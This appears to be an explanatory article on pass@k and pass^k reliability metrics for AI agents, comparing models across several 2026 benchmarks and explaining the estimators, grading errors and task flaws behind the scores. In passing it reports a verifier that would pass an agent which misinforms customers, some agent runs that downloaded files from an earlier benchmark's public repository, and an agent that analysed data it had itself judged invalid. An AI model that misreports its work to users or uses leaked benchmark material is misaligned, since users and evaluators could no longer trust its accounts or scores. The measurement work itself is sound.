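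The same approach can estimate pass^k for a single task. With the uniform prior, 8 successes in 10 attempts give an expected pass^8 of 17.0%, and 20 successes in 20 give an expected pass^20 of 51% (both calculated from the updated distribution). For one task, these estimates are more sensible than 2.2% and 100%, but they depend heavily on the prior. If an agent completes many of a benchmark's tasks practically every time, the uniform prior will make its estimated pass^20 much too low.

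### When attempts aren't independent

All of these methods assume that attempts at the same task are independent, but a shared cause can break this assumption. If an agent completes a task whenever an outside service is working, and the service is down on one day in ten, the agent's success rate is 90%. Eight attempts on separate days, with unrelated outages, all succeed 43% of the time, while eight attempts on the same day all succeed 90% of the time because they either all work or all fail. An evaluator who runs every attempt on the same day will therefore overestimate pass^8 for customers who arrive on different days and underestimate pass@8 for a user who can try again on later days.

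Attempts can also affect each other directly. If one attempt cancels an order and the next starts from the same database, the second agent faces a different task. To prevent this, Li and colleagues reset the database before each attempt and gave each attempt its own copy of the tools. Resetting the environment doesn't prevent failures caused by an outage or an overloaded server, so evaluators also need to spread attempts over time or record which ones ran together. Milletarì and Kundu leave extending their framework to dependent attempts for future work.

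## Which AI systems look strong under each score?

Claude Opus 5 has the highest pass@1 and pass^20 of the 18 models that Li and colleagues ran on Thinkingbox-Bench, but only the ninth-highest pass@20. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the highest pass@20 and comes sixth on both pass@1 and pass^20. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes fifth on pass@1, second on pass^20 and eleventh on pass@20. Smaller studies of scientific programming and industrial data analysis also find large differences between the scores, but their evidence about rankings is weaker.

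### What Thinkingbox-Bench tests

The benchmark's 507 tasks are set at five invented companies: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a bank and a consulting firm. At the first three, the agent serves customers or business partners, and at the other two it helps employees with things like software access and expenses. Li and colleagues, who were all Microsoft employees or interns, modelled the tasks on confidential records of real support cases and invented all the names and data. They don't claim the tasks are a representative sample of office work.

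In one type of task, an employee of the consulting firm wants to join the remaining onboarding courses. The agent has to check which courses the employee already has, add only the missing ones, and leave the support ticket open until the employee finishes them. It fails if it creates a duplicate enrolment or closes the ticket early.

The simulated users and the database check work much as they do in τ-bench. An attempt fails if any change to the database is wrong, missing or extra. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and found that in 81% of them the agent had changed at least one record and ended the conversation normally, so a check that looked only for those two things would have missed these failures.

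However, the verifier checks the agent's final message in only 30 of the tasks, so in the other 477 an agent can make the right changes, tell the customer something false about them, and still pass. The simulated users are also unusually easy to deal with, because they are instructed to stay patient, stick to one goal and never invent facts.

### The rankings

The table shows seven of the 18 models in order of pass@1. Most of the published pass^20 scores are plug-in estimates, so the table adds unbiased ones, calculated from the number of tasks each model completed on all 20 attempts. The last column is the share of tasks on which the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once.

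| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20, published | pass^20, unbiased | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 25.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 16.2% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 20.1% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 45.6% | 25% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 13.4% | 80% |
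| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 10.9% | 7.5% | 82% |

Claude Opus 5's published pass^20 equals its unbiased estimate, even though it succeeded on only some of its attempts at 160 tasks. The published scores therefore seem to mix two estimators, and the unbiased column is better for comparing models.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are nearly tied when given one attempt. GPT-5.4 is 12 points ahead on pass@20, while Opus 5 is 22 points ahead on pass^20. Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a single large graphics processor, also beats Opus 5 on pass@20, by 10 points. But it succeeded on all 20 attempts for only 38 tasks, compared with 241 for Opus 5.

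A model with a large lead on single attempts can lose it under pass^k or pass@k. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 32% of attempts, 20 points below Qwen3.8-27B, but it succeeded on every attempt at 70 tasks. A chart of failure rates in the same paper implies a success rate of about 38% for Opus 4.6, which would still put it 14 points behind. Opus 5 leads Kimi-K2.6 by 29 points on pass@1 but trails it by 5 points on pass@20.

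Some of the differences are too small to matter. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are 2 points apart on unbiased pass^20, well within the margin of error. Opus 5's 8-point lead over Astra on pass@1 is more reliable. About three quarters of that lead comes from tasks that Opus 5 completed only some of the time.

### GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, 58.3% and 57.4%, with standard errors of 2.0 and 1.6 points, so an evaluator who ran each task once would have no reason to prefer either model. But Astra is 29 points ahead on published pass^20, while Kimi-K3 is 23 points ahead on pass@20.

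The counts of tasks show how different they are:

| Result over 20 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Success every time | 231 tasks | 68 tasks |
| Some successes and some failures | 129 tasks | 408 tasks |
| Failure every time | 147 tasks | 31 tasks |

Astra's successes are concentrated on certain tasks, while Kimi-K3's are spread over most of them. Kimi-K3's success rate still varies a good deal from task to task. If it were 57% on every task, Kimi-K3 would almost never complete any of them 20 times in a row.

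Most of the tasks that Astra failed are possible, because Kimi-K3 completed at least 116 of those 147 tasks at least once. Astra's pass@1 ranges from 47% in car insurance to 72% in retail, so each company must have both tasks that Astra reliably completes and tasks that it reliably fails.

Li and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if the model's server returns an error, so technical faults could have affected the comparison. These faults probably weren't common enough to explain the gap. In a sample of 9,157 conversations with other models, 63 ended in a technical error. At that rate, a perfect agent that attempted each task 20 times would fail at least once on about 13% of tasks. Kimi-K3 failed at least once on at least 163 (71%) of the 231 tasks that Astra always completed. But the sample doesn't show how often the servers running Kimi-K3 and Astra failed.

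It is much harder to tell why Astra fails the same tasks every time. It may misread a rule the same way on each attempt, lack a skill the task needs, or consistently choose a reasonable action that the benchmark doesn't accept. The last is possible because each task has only one correct final database, although Li and colleagues tried to remove tasks with several defensible outcomes. Their classification of failures doesn't help much, because it puts 97% of Astra's failed attempts and 85% of Kimi-K3's in the same broad category, in which the agent runs into a problem with a tool and doesn't recover.

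The results also don't show what made Astra so consistent. Consistency isn't a general feature of OpenAI's models, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran with the same settings and had mixed results on about two thirds of the tasks. Claude Opus 5, from a different developer, is much closer to Astra in consistency. These models all ran at medium reasoning effort with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, and their rankings could be different with more effort or a higher limit.

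### Scientific programming

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested 15 models on writing programs for finite element analysis, which calculates, for example, how a plate bends under a load by dividing it into many small pieces. Each model had five attempts at each of 17 tasks, and a program passed if its outputs matched those of a reference program on a fixed set of inputs.

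In the basic setting, the model wrote the program in a single response and couldn't run it. Six models also worked as agents in two scaffolds. SimpleAgent only lets the model run Python code and submit its answer, while OpenHands is a general-purpose coding agent with access to files, a command line and a web browser. In another experiment, one model wrote the program and another tested it.

| System | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
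|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, single response | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, single response | 82.4% | 95.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, single response | 82.4% | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, single response | 78.8% | 90.6% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, SimpleAgent | 85.9% | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenHands | 84.7% | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, single response | 54.1% | 70.6% | 38.8% |
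| GPT-5.6 Luna, SimpleAgent | 57.6% | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 as tester | 92.9% | 97.6% | 88.8% |

Among the single-response systems, Gemini 4 Argon leads on pass@3 and Claude Fable 5.1 leads on pass^3. Claude Opus 5 scores higher with SimpleAgent on pass@3, but slightly higher with OpenHands on pass^3. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra have the same pass@1, but Argon is 2.4 points ahead on both pass@3 and pass^3. For any k above 2, one system can lead another on both pass@k and pass^k even when their pass@1 is equal.

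These reversals depend on very few attempts. Argon succeeded in one of five attempts at a difficult plate-bending task that Fable never completed. That one success adds 3.5 points to Argon's pass@3, which is more than Argon's lead over Fable.

The comparison between Opus 5's two scaffolds is similarly fragile. SimpleAgent's 5.3-point lead on pass@3 equals the credit it gets for one task, which it completed in two of five attempts and OpenHands never completed. Both scaffolds completed 13 of the 17 tasks every time, so they are practically tied on pass^3. OpenHands also had internet access, and some of its runs downloaded files from the public repository of an earlier version of the benchmark.

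A change to a system can also look worthwhile under one score but not under the other. Giving GPT-5.6 Luna the SimpleAgent scaffold raised its pass@3 by 10 points but left its pass^3 almost unchanged.

The pair in which GPT-6 Astra wrote the program and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it did best on both scores. The pair's pass@3 was only 4 points higher than that of Astra's single responses, because there was little room to improve, but its pass^3 was 20 points higher. Hamdi and colleagues didn't test Astra alone in a scaffold, so part of this gain may come from Astra being able to run and revise its code rather than from Fable's testing.

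Pass@3 doesn't measure whether a model can tell which of its three programs is correct. Hamdi and colleagues therefore also asked each model to write tests, and checked whether those tests accepted the reference program and rejected programs with known faults. Fable, the best at writing programs in a single response, wrote successful tests only 49.9% of the time. GPT-6 Astra led with 82.6%, and GPT-5.6 Luna came third with 74.3%, although only 54.1% of its own programs were correct. Fable may therefore need another model's tests to identify a correct program among repeated attempts.

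### Knowing when to stop

How often an agent succeeds can depend on the kind of decision a task requires. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 industrial quality control tasks, with three attempts at each. The agent analyses data in stages, and at certain points it has to decide from the results whether to continue, use a different analysis or stop.

In one case, inspectors decide by eye whether circuit boards are acceptable. If they still disagree too much after the company rewrites its criteria, the reject figures aren't reliable and the project has to stop. GPT-6 Astra correctly handled a version of this case in which the new criteria worked. In another version, the inspectors' agreement score was 0.55, below the required 0.60. Astra reported that the inspection method had failed, but analysed the reject figures anyway.

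Peng and colleagues compared agents' decisions at the same point in a project when the data differed. On their first attempts, agents chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% when they should have stopped or changed course. A task counted as a success only if the agent made every decision correctly. By that standard, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% across models, and pass^3 from 10% to 29%.

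On the 18 tasks that required a different analysis, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best score was 2 tasks out of 18. Only 6 of the 234 first attempts at these tasks succeeded, and the agents made the same kind of mistake nearly every time, so the low scores mostly reflect consistent failure. A low pass^k can come from a system that almost never succeeds as well as from one that succeeds only half the time.

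The size of the problem also depends on the verifier, which counts a forbidden calculation as a failure even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts read the reports from 32 such failures and found that in 15 the agent had either withheld the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. In the other 17, the agent relied on evidence it should have rejected.

The instructions also made a large difference. When Peng and colleagues told agents that stopping for a good reason counted as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's correct decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, while its correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek-v4-pro stayed at 23% on decisions to stop or change course. So a ranking on these tasks can partly reflect how each model responds to the wording of the instructions.

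### When the order can't change

Sometimes pass@1 is enough to show that one system will beat another on both scores. By Jensen's inequality, a system with a pass@1 of P has a pass^k between P^k and P and a pass@k between P and 1 − (1 − P)^k. If another system has a pass@1 of Q on the same tasks, the first is certain to have:

- the higher pass^k if P^k is greater than Q
- the higher pass@k if P is greater than 1 − (1 − Q)^k

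Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed GRADUS, a method that turns the rules and tools of a simulated company into training tasks, and tested it on τ²-bench with five attempts per task. On the telecom tasks, training raised the pass@1 of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 38% to 97%.

If these averages are accurate, the trained model's pass^5 is at least 0.97^5, or 86%, and the original model's is at most 38%. The trained model's pass@5 is at least 97%, and the original model's is at most 91%. The trained model therefore leads on both scores, though the size of its lead can vary.

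A smaller lead gives no such guarantee. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 92% of the telecom tasks, 5 points fewer than the trained model. The trained model's pass^5 could be as low as 86%, so Opus 4.5 might be ahead on that score. Both models had a pass@1 of 89% on the retail tasks, so either could be ahead on the other scores.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as k grows. Claude Opus 5's pass@1 of 66.5% on Thinkingbox-Bench guarantees only that its pass^20 is at least 0.03%. That guarantee alone leaves open that it scores below MiniMax-M2.5 on pass^20, though MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded on only 0.19% of its attempts. Real systems are rarely that extreme. MiniMax-M2.5 never completed any task on all 20 attempts, so its actual pass^20 was zero.

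Ping and colleagues also measured how much two models gained from more attempts. Qwen3-235B had a pass@1 of 61% and a pass@4 of 84% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 had a pass@1 of 64% and a pass@4 of only 72% on one group of tasks from CAR-Bench, which tests voice assistants in cars. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task in that group, its pass@4 would have been 98%. The two models' results come from different tasks, so they don't show which model is better.

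The choice of tasks can reverse a ranking even on pass@1. To find harder tasks, Ping and colleagues kept only those that Opus 4.5 completed in at most five of eight attempts. Opus 4.5 scored 88% to GPT-5.2's 82% on the original airline tasks, but 52% to GPT-5.2's 64% on the harder ones. The reversal is partly due to the filter, which removed the tasks that Opus 4.5 did best on. The same filter would lower its pass^k even more at large k, since most of that score comes from tasks that a system completes nearly every time.

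## Why does an agent that has done a task once fail to repeat it?

An agent can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on another because of randomness in the model, small differences in its environment, ambiguous instructions, or a plan that works only some of the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) tested these causes on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. Sometimes the task or the verifier is at fault rather than the agent.

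Their main example is Agent S3, which several of the same researchers had built, running on GPT-5. In ten attempts per task, it succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on about 36%. It therefore had mixed results on about 42% and never completed the remaining 22%. Some of the mixed results probably come from tasks that it usually completes, since an agent with a 90% success rate still has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts.

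### How the experiments compared conditions

Agents made three attempts at each task under each condition, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used two statistical tests to compare the conditions task by task. McNemar's test counts the tasks that an agent completed on all three attempts under one condition but not the other, and checks whether the split between the two conditions is more uneven than chance would explain. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes on each task, so it also detects smaller changes, such as from one success to two.

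A change can raise pass^3 just by making an agent more successful in general. The last column of the table therefore shows pass^3 divided by pass^1, as a rough guide to consistency. This is the chance that, for a randomly chosen successful attempt, the other two attempts at the same task also succeeded.

| Change | Model | pass^1 | pass^3 | Other two also succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling randomness | Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% → 29.3% | 22.2% → 16.6% | 67% → 57% |
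| | OpenCUA | 22.6% → 25.9% | 12.5% → 18.0% | 55% → 69% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% → 29.0% | 15.2% → 20.5% | 60% → 71% |
| Cosmetic screen changes | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 56.1% | 45.4% → 41.6% | 79% → 74% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 67.5% | 61.2% → 55.7% | 87% → 83% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% → 51.6% | 35.7% → 35.5% | 70% → 69% |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% | 79% → 85% |
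| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% | 87% → 92% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% | 70% → 69% |
| Clearer instructions, then a plan revised once | GPT-5 | 68.1% → 72.5% | 57.6% → 65.1% | 85% → 90% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% → 73.0% | 67.3% → 66.2% | 92% → 91% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 55.5% → 56.3% | 38.2% → 42.4% | 69% → 75% |

### Randomness in the model

Even at a temperature of zero, rounding differences can change a model's output. These differences depend partly on how many requests the server is processing at once, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore combined a temperature of zero with batch-invariant inference, which prevents other requests on the server from affecting the result.

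Setting the temperature to zero significantly improved pass^3 for OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5 but significantly lowered it for Qwen3-VL-8B. The results probably differ because a model at temperature zero always takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability. This prevents occasional mistakes when that action is right, but stops the model from trying something better when it is wrong. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that some randomness also helps an agent adapt to small changes on the screen.

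All three models still had a much lower pass^3 than pass^1. If the model and the computer behaved identically every time, each task would always succeed or always fail, and the two scores would be equal. Most of the remaining variation therefore probably comes from the computer or the internet. For example, a web page may load a second later than on an earlier attempt and give the agent a different screenshot.

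In another version of the experiment, the model also wrote a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot and followed it on every attempt. Pass^3 was 21.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, close to its original score, 18.8% for OpenCUA, and 16.9% for UI-TARS-1.5, which was lower than without the fixed plan. Reusing a plan makes attempts more similar, but it also repeats any mistake in the plan. The UI-TARS-1.5 result is uncertain because the paper reports a net gain of 14 tasks over the original setting, while the rise in pass^3 corresponds to only about 6 tasks.

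### Cosmetic changes to the screen

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the effect of small changes in the environment by altering the cursor size, icons, dock position, time zone and, in one version, the wallpaper. Each agent made one attempt on the normal desktop and one on each of two altered desktops.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 20 fewer tasks on all three attempts, a significant drop. GPT-5's pass^3 fell by about 4 points, which wasn't significant, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed. The comparison understates the effect on single attempts, because one of the three attempts was the same in both conditions. If that attempt was typical, Claude's success rate on the altered desktops was about 4 points lower, not 2.7 as in the table. Changing the time zone may also be more than cosmetic, since it could change the correct answer to a task that depends on today's date.

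### Unclear instructions

The OSWorld task "Make Times New Roman the default font" could apply to the open document or to all future documents, but the verifier accepts only the second meaning. An agent that switches between the two meanings will pass some attempts and fail others, even if it carries out its choice perfectly each time.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave GPT-5 the verifier's code and asked it to add to the instructions any details that the verifier checked but the original wording left out. They manually corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions, because 20 had made the task impossible and 5 trivial. In one case, GPT-5 had misread the verifier's code and changed a request to brighten an image into a request to darken it.

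Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's pass^3 by 12 points and Claude's by 6. They also helped Kimi K2.5 succeed more often, but it became no more consistent by the table's measure, and its gain in pass^3 wasn't significant.

These results overstate how much an ordinary user could gain by writing more carefully, because the extra details came from the verifier. Some of the new instructions also made tasks easier. In one task, the agent had to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet using his Google Scholar page. The rewritten instructions gave the page's address, listed the columns to fill in and explained where to find each value, and the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

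In other cases, the new wording compensated for a faulty verifier. One task asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the verifier accepted only a list of three. Agents failed all three attempts with the original instruction and succeeded on all three with the rewritten one, which asked for three addresses.

In another experiment, agents could retry up to five times after a failure. When a simulated user explained what was wrong, pass^3 was 63.2% for GPT-5, 70.6% for Claude and 63.4% for Kimi K2.5. When agents learned only that they had failed, the scores were 55.7%, 66.8% and 49.6%, respectively. Scores were thus 4 to 14 points higher with an explanation than with retries alone. Both versions relied on the verifier to detect the failure, and an agent in ordinary use usually can't rely on one.

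### Plans that work only some of the time

Agents can also approach the same clear instruction in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to take similar kinds of actions on each attempt but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested whether a better plan would help. They had a language model compare an agent's earlier attempts at a task, using the verifier's results to tell successes from failures, and then write a plan and a list of things to do and avoid. The model revised both after three more attempts.

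GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 61.8% with the first plan and 65.1% with the second. Kimi K2.5's rose from 38.2% to 43.5% with the first plan, then fell to 42.4% with the second. Kimi's result with the first plan is the clearest evidence that variation in planning causes inconsistency, because pass^3 rose by 5 points while pass^1 rose by only 1.

Claude's pass^3 fell from 67.3% to 63.2% with the first plan and rose to 66.2% with the second. The researchers suspect that Claude often changes files through code, so the model that reviewed its attempts couldn't see everything it had done. The other two models' gains came from practising the same tasks with the verifier's help, so they don't show that the agents would be more consistent on new tasks.

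### The steps where agents go wrong

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared each attempt at a τ-bench task with a successful reference attempt to find which actions distinguish success from failure. Each extra or missing action of the kind that changes the database reduced the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and domain. An extra or missing lookup reduced them by at most 19%.

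This is partly because τ-bench's verifier checks the final database and ignores lookups. But it suggests where to add safeguards. Cuadron and colleagues reminded agents of the rules before each database change and made them ask the simulated customer for confirmation. They also shortened the conversation history. Together, these changes raised a Qwen3 model's average success rate from 58.5% to 78.2% on a corrected version of the airline tasks. Cuadron and colleagues didn't report the effect on pass^k.

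### Wrong answer keys and ambiguous tasks

The airline tasks needed correcting because many of the original expected solutions were wrong. In one task, the expected solution is to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, but the airline's policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer doesn't want to do. The expected solution to one retail task also breaks the shop's policy, by exchanging an item for an identical one.

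Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked details. For example, an instruction might tell the simulated customer to pay with "the credit card" when the customer has two cards and the verifier accepts only one.

The certificate task's expected answer is wrong, so an agent that always follows the policy scores zero on both pass@8 and pass^8, while one that wrongly issues the certificate one time in five scores 83% on pass@8. Ambiguous instructions can make an agent look much less consistent than it is. If the customer or agent chooses randomly between two credit cards, an otherwise perfect agent succeeds 50% of the time, which gives a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%.

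Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) uses this audit. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the full airline set flags 24 of the 50 tasks for problems such as wrong answers, contradictions with the policy and unclear descriptions. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set leaves those tasks out. Each page lists 13 agents, but not necessarily the same ones, so only a rough comparison is possible:

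| | Full set, 50 tasks | Cleaned set, 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest pass@1 | 21.3% | 32.1% |
| Median pass@1 | 47.2% | 65.4% |
| Highest pass@1 | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| Chance that two attempts at a task have different results, median agent | 30% | 29% |

The last row is calculated from the leaderboards' consistency scores, assuming five attempts per task. Removing the faulty tasks raised success rates considerably but left agents about as inconsistent as before. Rabanser and colleagues compared the same agents on both sets and also found that accuracy rose for every agent but consistency didn't reliably improve. Faulty tasks therefore don't explain most of the inconsistency on this benchmark, although 26 tasks are too few to measure the effect precisely.

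Cuadron and colleagues repaired the faulty tasks instead of removing them. GPT-5's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%, and the Qwen3 model's from 49.3% to 58.5%. GPT-5 went from last of the three to first, so errors in a benchmark can change which system looks best even on a single attempt.

### How grading errors affect each score

A verifier can also make occasional mistakes on a task with a correct answer. If it wrongly fails a random 2% of successful attempts, even a perfect agent will have a recorded success rate of 98% and a pass^8 of 0.98^8, or about 85%. If it instead wrongly passes a random 2% of failed attempts, an agent that never succeeds will have a pass@8 of 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%.

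| Score | Perfect agent, 2% of successes wrongly failed | Agent that always fails, 2% of failures wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 98% | 2% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 15% |
| pass^8 | 85% | almost 0% |
| pass@100 | almost 100% | 87% |
| pass^100 | 13% | almost 0% |

Wrongly failed attempts mainly lower pass^k, while wrongly passed attempts mainly raise pass@k. Both effects grow with k, but only if the errors vary between attempts. If the verifier always fails the same 2% of tasks, a perfect agent scores 98% on both pass@k and pass^k for every k.

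An erratic simulated customer has the same effect as a verifier that wrongly fails attempts. If the customer gives the wrong order number in 2% of conversations and this always makes the agent fail, no agent can have a pass^8 above about 85%.

Real grading errors can be much more common than 2%. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) used both a language model and a program to grade 99 conversations on automatically generated retail tasks. The two graders agreed on only 74% of the conversations. They would have agreed on about 71% by chance, so their kappa was only 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The graders may have been checking different things, but switching from one to the other would change the result for 26% of the conversations.

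Evaluators can look for these errors by reading a small number of attempts. For pass^k, the most useful attempts to read are failures on tasks where the agent nearly always succeeds, because a single success wrongly marked as a failure can remove most of a task's credit. For pass@k, the most useful are successes on tasks where the agent nearly always fails.

### What identical repeats leave out

Repeating a task with the same wording doesn't show how an agent handles other wordings. Suppose an agent always succeeds with four wordings of a request and always fails with a fifth. If a benchmark uses one of the first four, the agent's pass^8 is 100%. But if eight customers each choose one of the five at random, the chance that the agent succeeds with all of them is 17%. τ-bench partly avoids this problem because the simulated customer's wording varies, but OSWorld gives the agent the same instruction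 every time.

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents with five rewordings of each task, including some with typos and abbreviations. They also changed the format of data and the names of tool inputs, and made some tool calls fail. Most models handled the technical changes well, but some were much more sensitive than others to rewording.

On Princeton HAL's cleaned airline tasks, the median agent kept 93% of its normal accuracy when requests were reworded, and the worst kept 74%. Rewording affected several models more on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and other tools. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because a small misunderstanding can lead an agent to follow a completely different line of research, while an airline agent has only a few possible actions.

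A pass^k score also applies only to the conditions at the time of the test. The company may later update its database, tools or model, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations over time and under different conditions.

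## When is one success enough, and when must every attempt succeed?

One success is enough if somebody can recognise it, the failed attempts do no lasting harm, and the extra attempts don't take too much time or money. Pass@k then describes how useful a system is in practice. Pass^k fits better when a single failure can spoil the whole result.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering post from January 2026, gives developers similar advice. It recommends pass@k for tools where one success matters and pass^k for agents whose users expect reliable behaviour every time. It notes that developers often care most about the first attempt in coding, which pass@1 measures.

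Each of the three conditions can fail on its own. A programmer with no tests may not be able to tell which of ten programs works. An agent that has emailed a customer can't take the email back. And ten attempts at a long research task can cost more than the answer is worth. An attempt is worth making if the success rate multiplied by the value of a success exceeds the cost of the attempt. But the success rate is usually unknown, and each failure is a reason to lower the estimate of it.

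### Open problems in mathematics

Computer-checkable proofs nearly meet all three conditions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released the set on September 1.

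An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A separate program accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the given statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes Lean's check from start to finish. A failed attempt therefore takes time and money but is very unlikely to leave anyone with a false proof.

In the official run, each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a third, but doing so cost $405, so it didn't count.

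Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

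If all these attempts had followed the same rules, and Astra had failed every attempt at the other 63 conjectures, the unbiased estimators would give a pass@3 of 7% (five conjectures) and a pass^3 of 3% (two). Pass@3 is more relevant for mathematics. A conjecture needs only one valid proof, so the two failed attempts at #548 don't make the successful one less valuable.

But these aren't proper benchmark scores. Budgets and setups varied, and some conjectures got more attempts than others, so Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives Astra's score as the 3% from the official run.

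The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved conjecture, but the extra attempts brought the total to more than $220,000, or $44,000 per solved conjecture. Much of the money went on conjectures that Astra never solved, including 56 that it attempted a total of 172 times. Repeated attempts help most on problems like #548, where the success rate is neither very high nor close to zero.

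Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. An announced proof with an undisclosed number of attempts is like a pass@k score with an unknown k. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by October 29. Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI lists outside solutions for context but doesn't count them towards any model's score.

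Even a Lean proof needs some human judgment. When OpenAI published Lean-checked solutions to ten other problems in August, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem. Requiring Lean can also make a correct argument much harder to submit. An OpenAI model's 18-page proof settling another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise. Astra may therefore have found some arguments that it couldn't turn into accepted proofs.

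Anthropic warns that if a frontier model never succeeds in 100 attempts, the task is most often broken. That is sensible advice for tasks with a known solution, but a model may fail every attempt at an open problem because the problem is too hard.

### When a failure stands

A customer-service agent often meets none of the three conditions. Success can be checked on τ-bench because each task comes with the correct final database, but nobody has written one for a real customer's request. If the agent refunds the wrong amount, the company may not notice, and getting the next refund right doesn't bring the money back.

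Inconsistency can also be harmful in itself. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. Treating customers with identical cases differently can damage the company's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

Still, pass^k isn't always the right score for this kind of work. Suppose each wrong refund costs $50 and has no other consequences. If an agent handles 1,000 requests with a 95% average success rate, its mistakes cost about $2,500, however they are spread across types of request. Pass@1 is enough to calculate that total. Pass^k becomes important when the first failure does disproportionate damage, for example because it breaks a contract or makes the customer leave.

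How failures are distributed across tasks also affects what a company can do about them. System A in the ten-task example always fails the same four tasks, so a company could give those to its staff and leave the other six to A. System B has the same average success rate but fails each task 40% of the time, so dividing the tasks this way would not help.

An agent can be less reliable when a person reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that programmers have adopted coding assistants despite their mistakes because a person reads the code before using it. An agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a good assistant but too unreliable to work alone.

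### Retrying with a perfect checker

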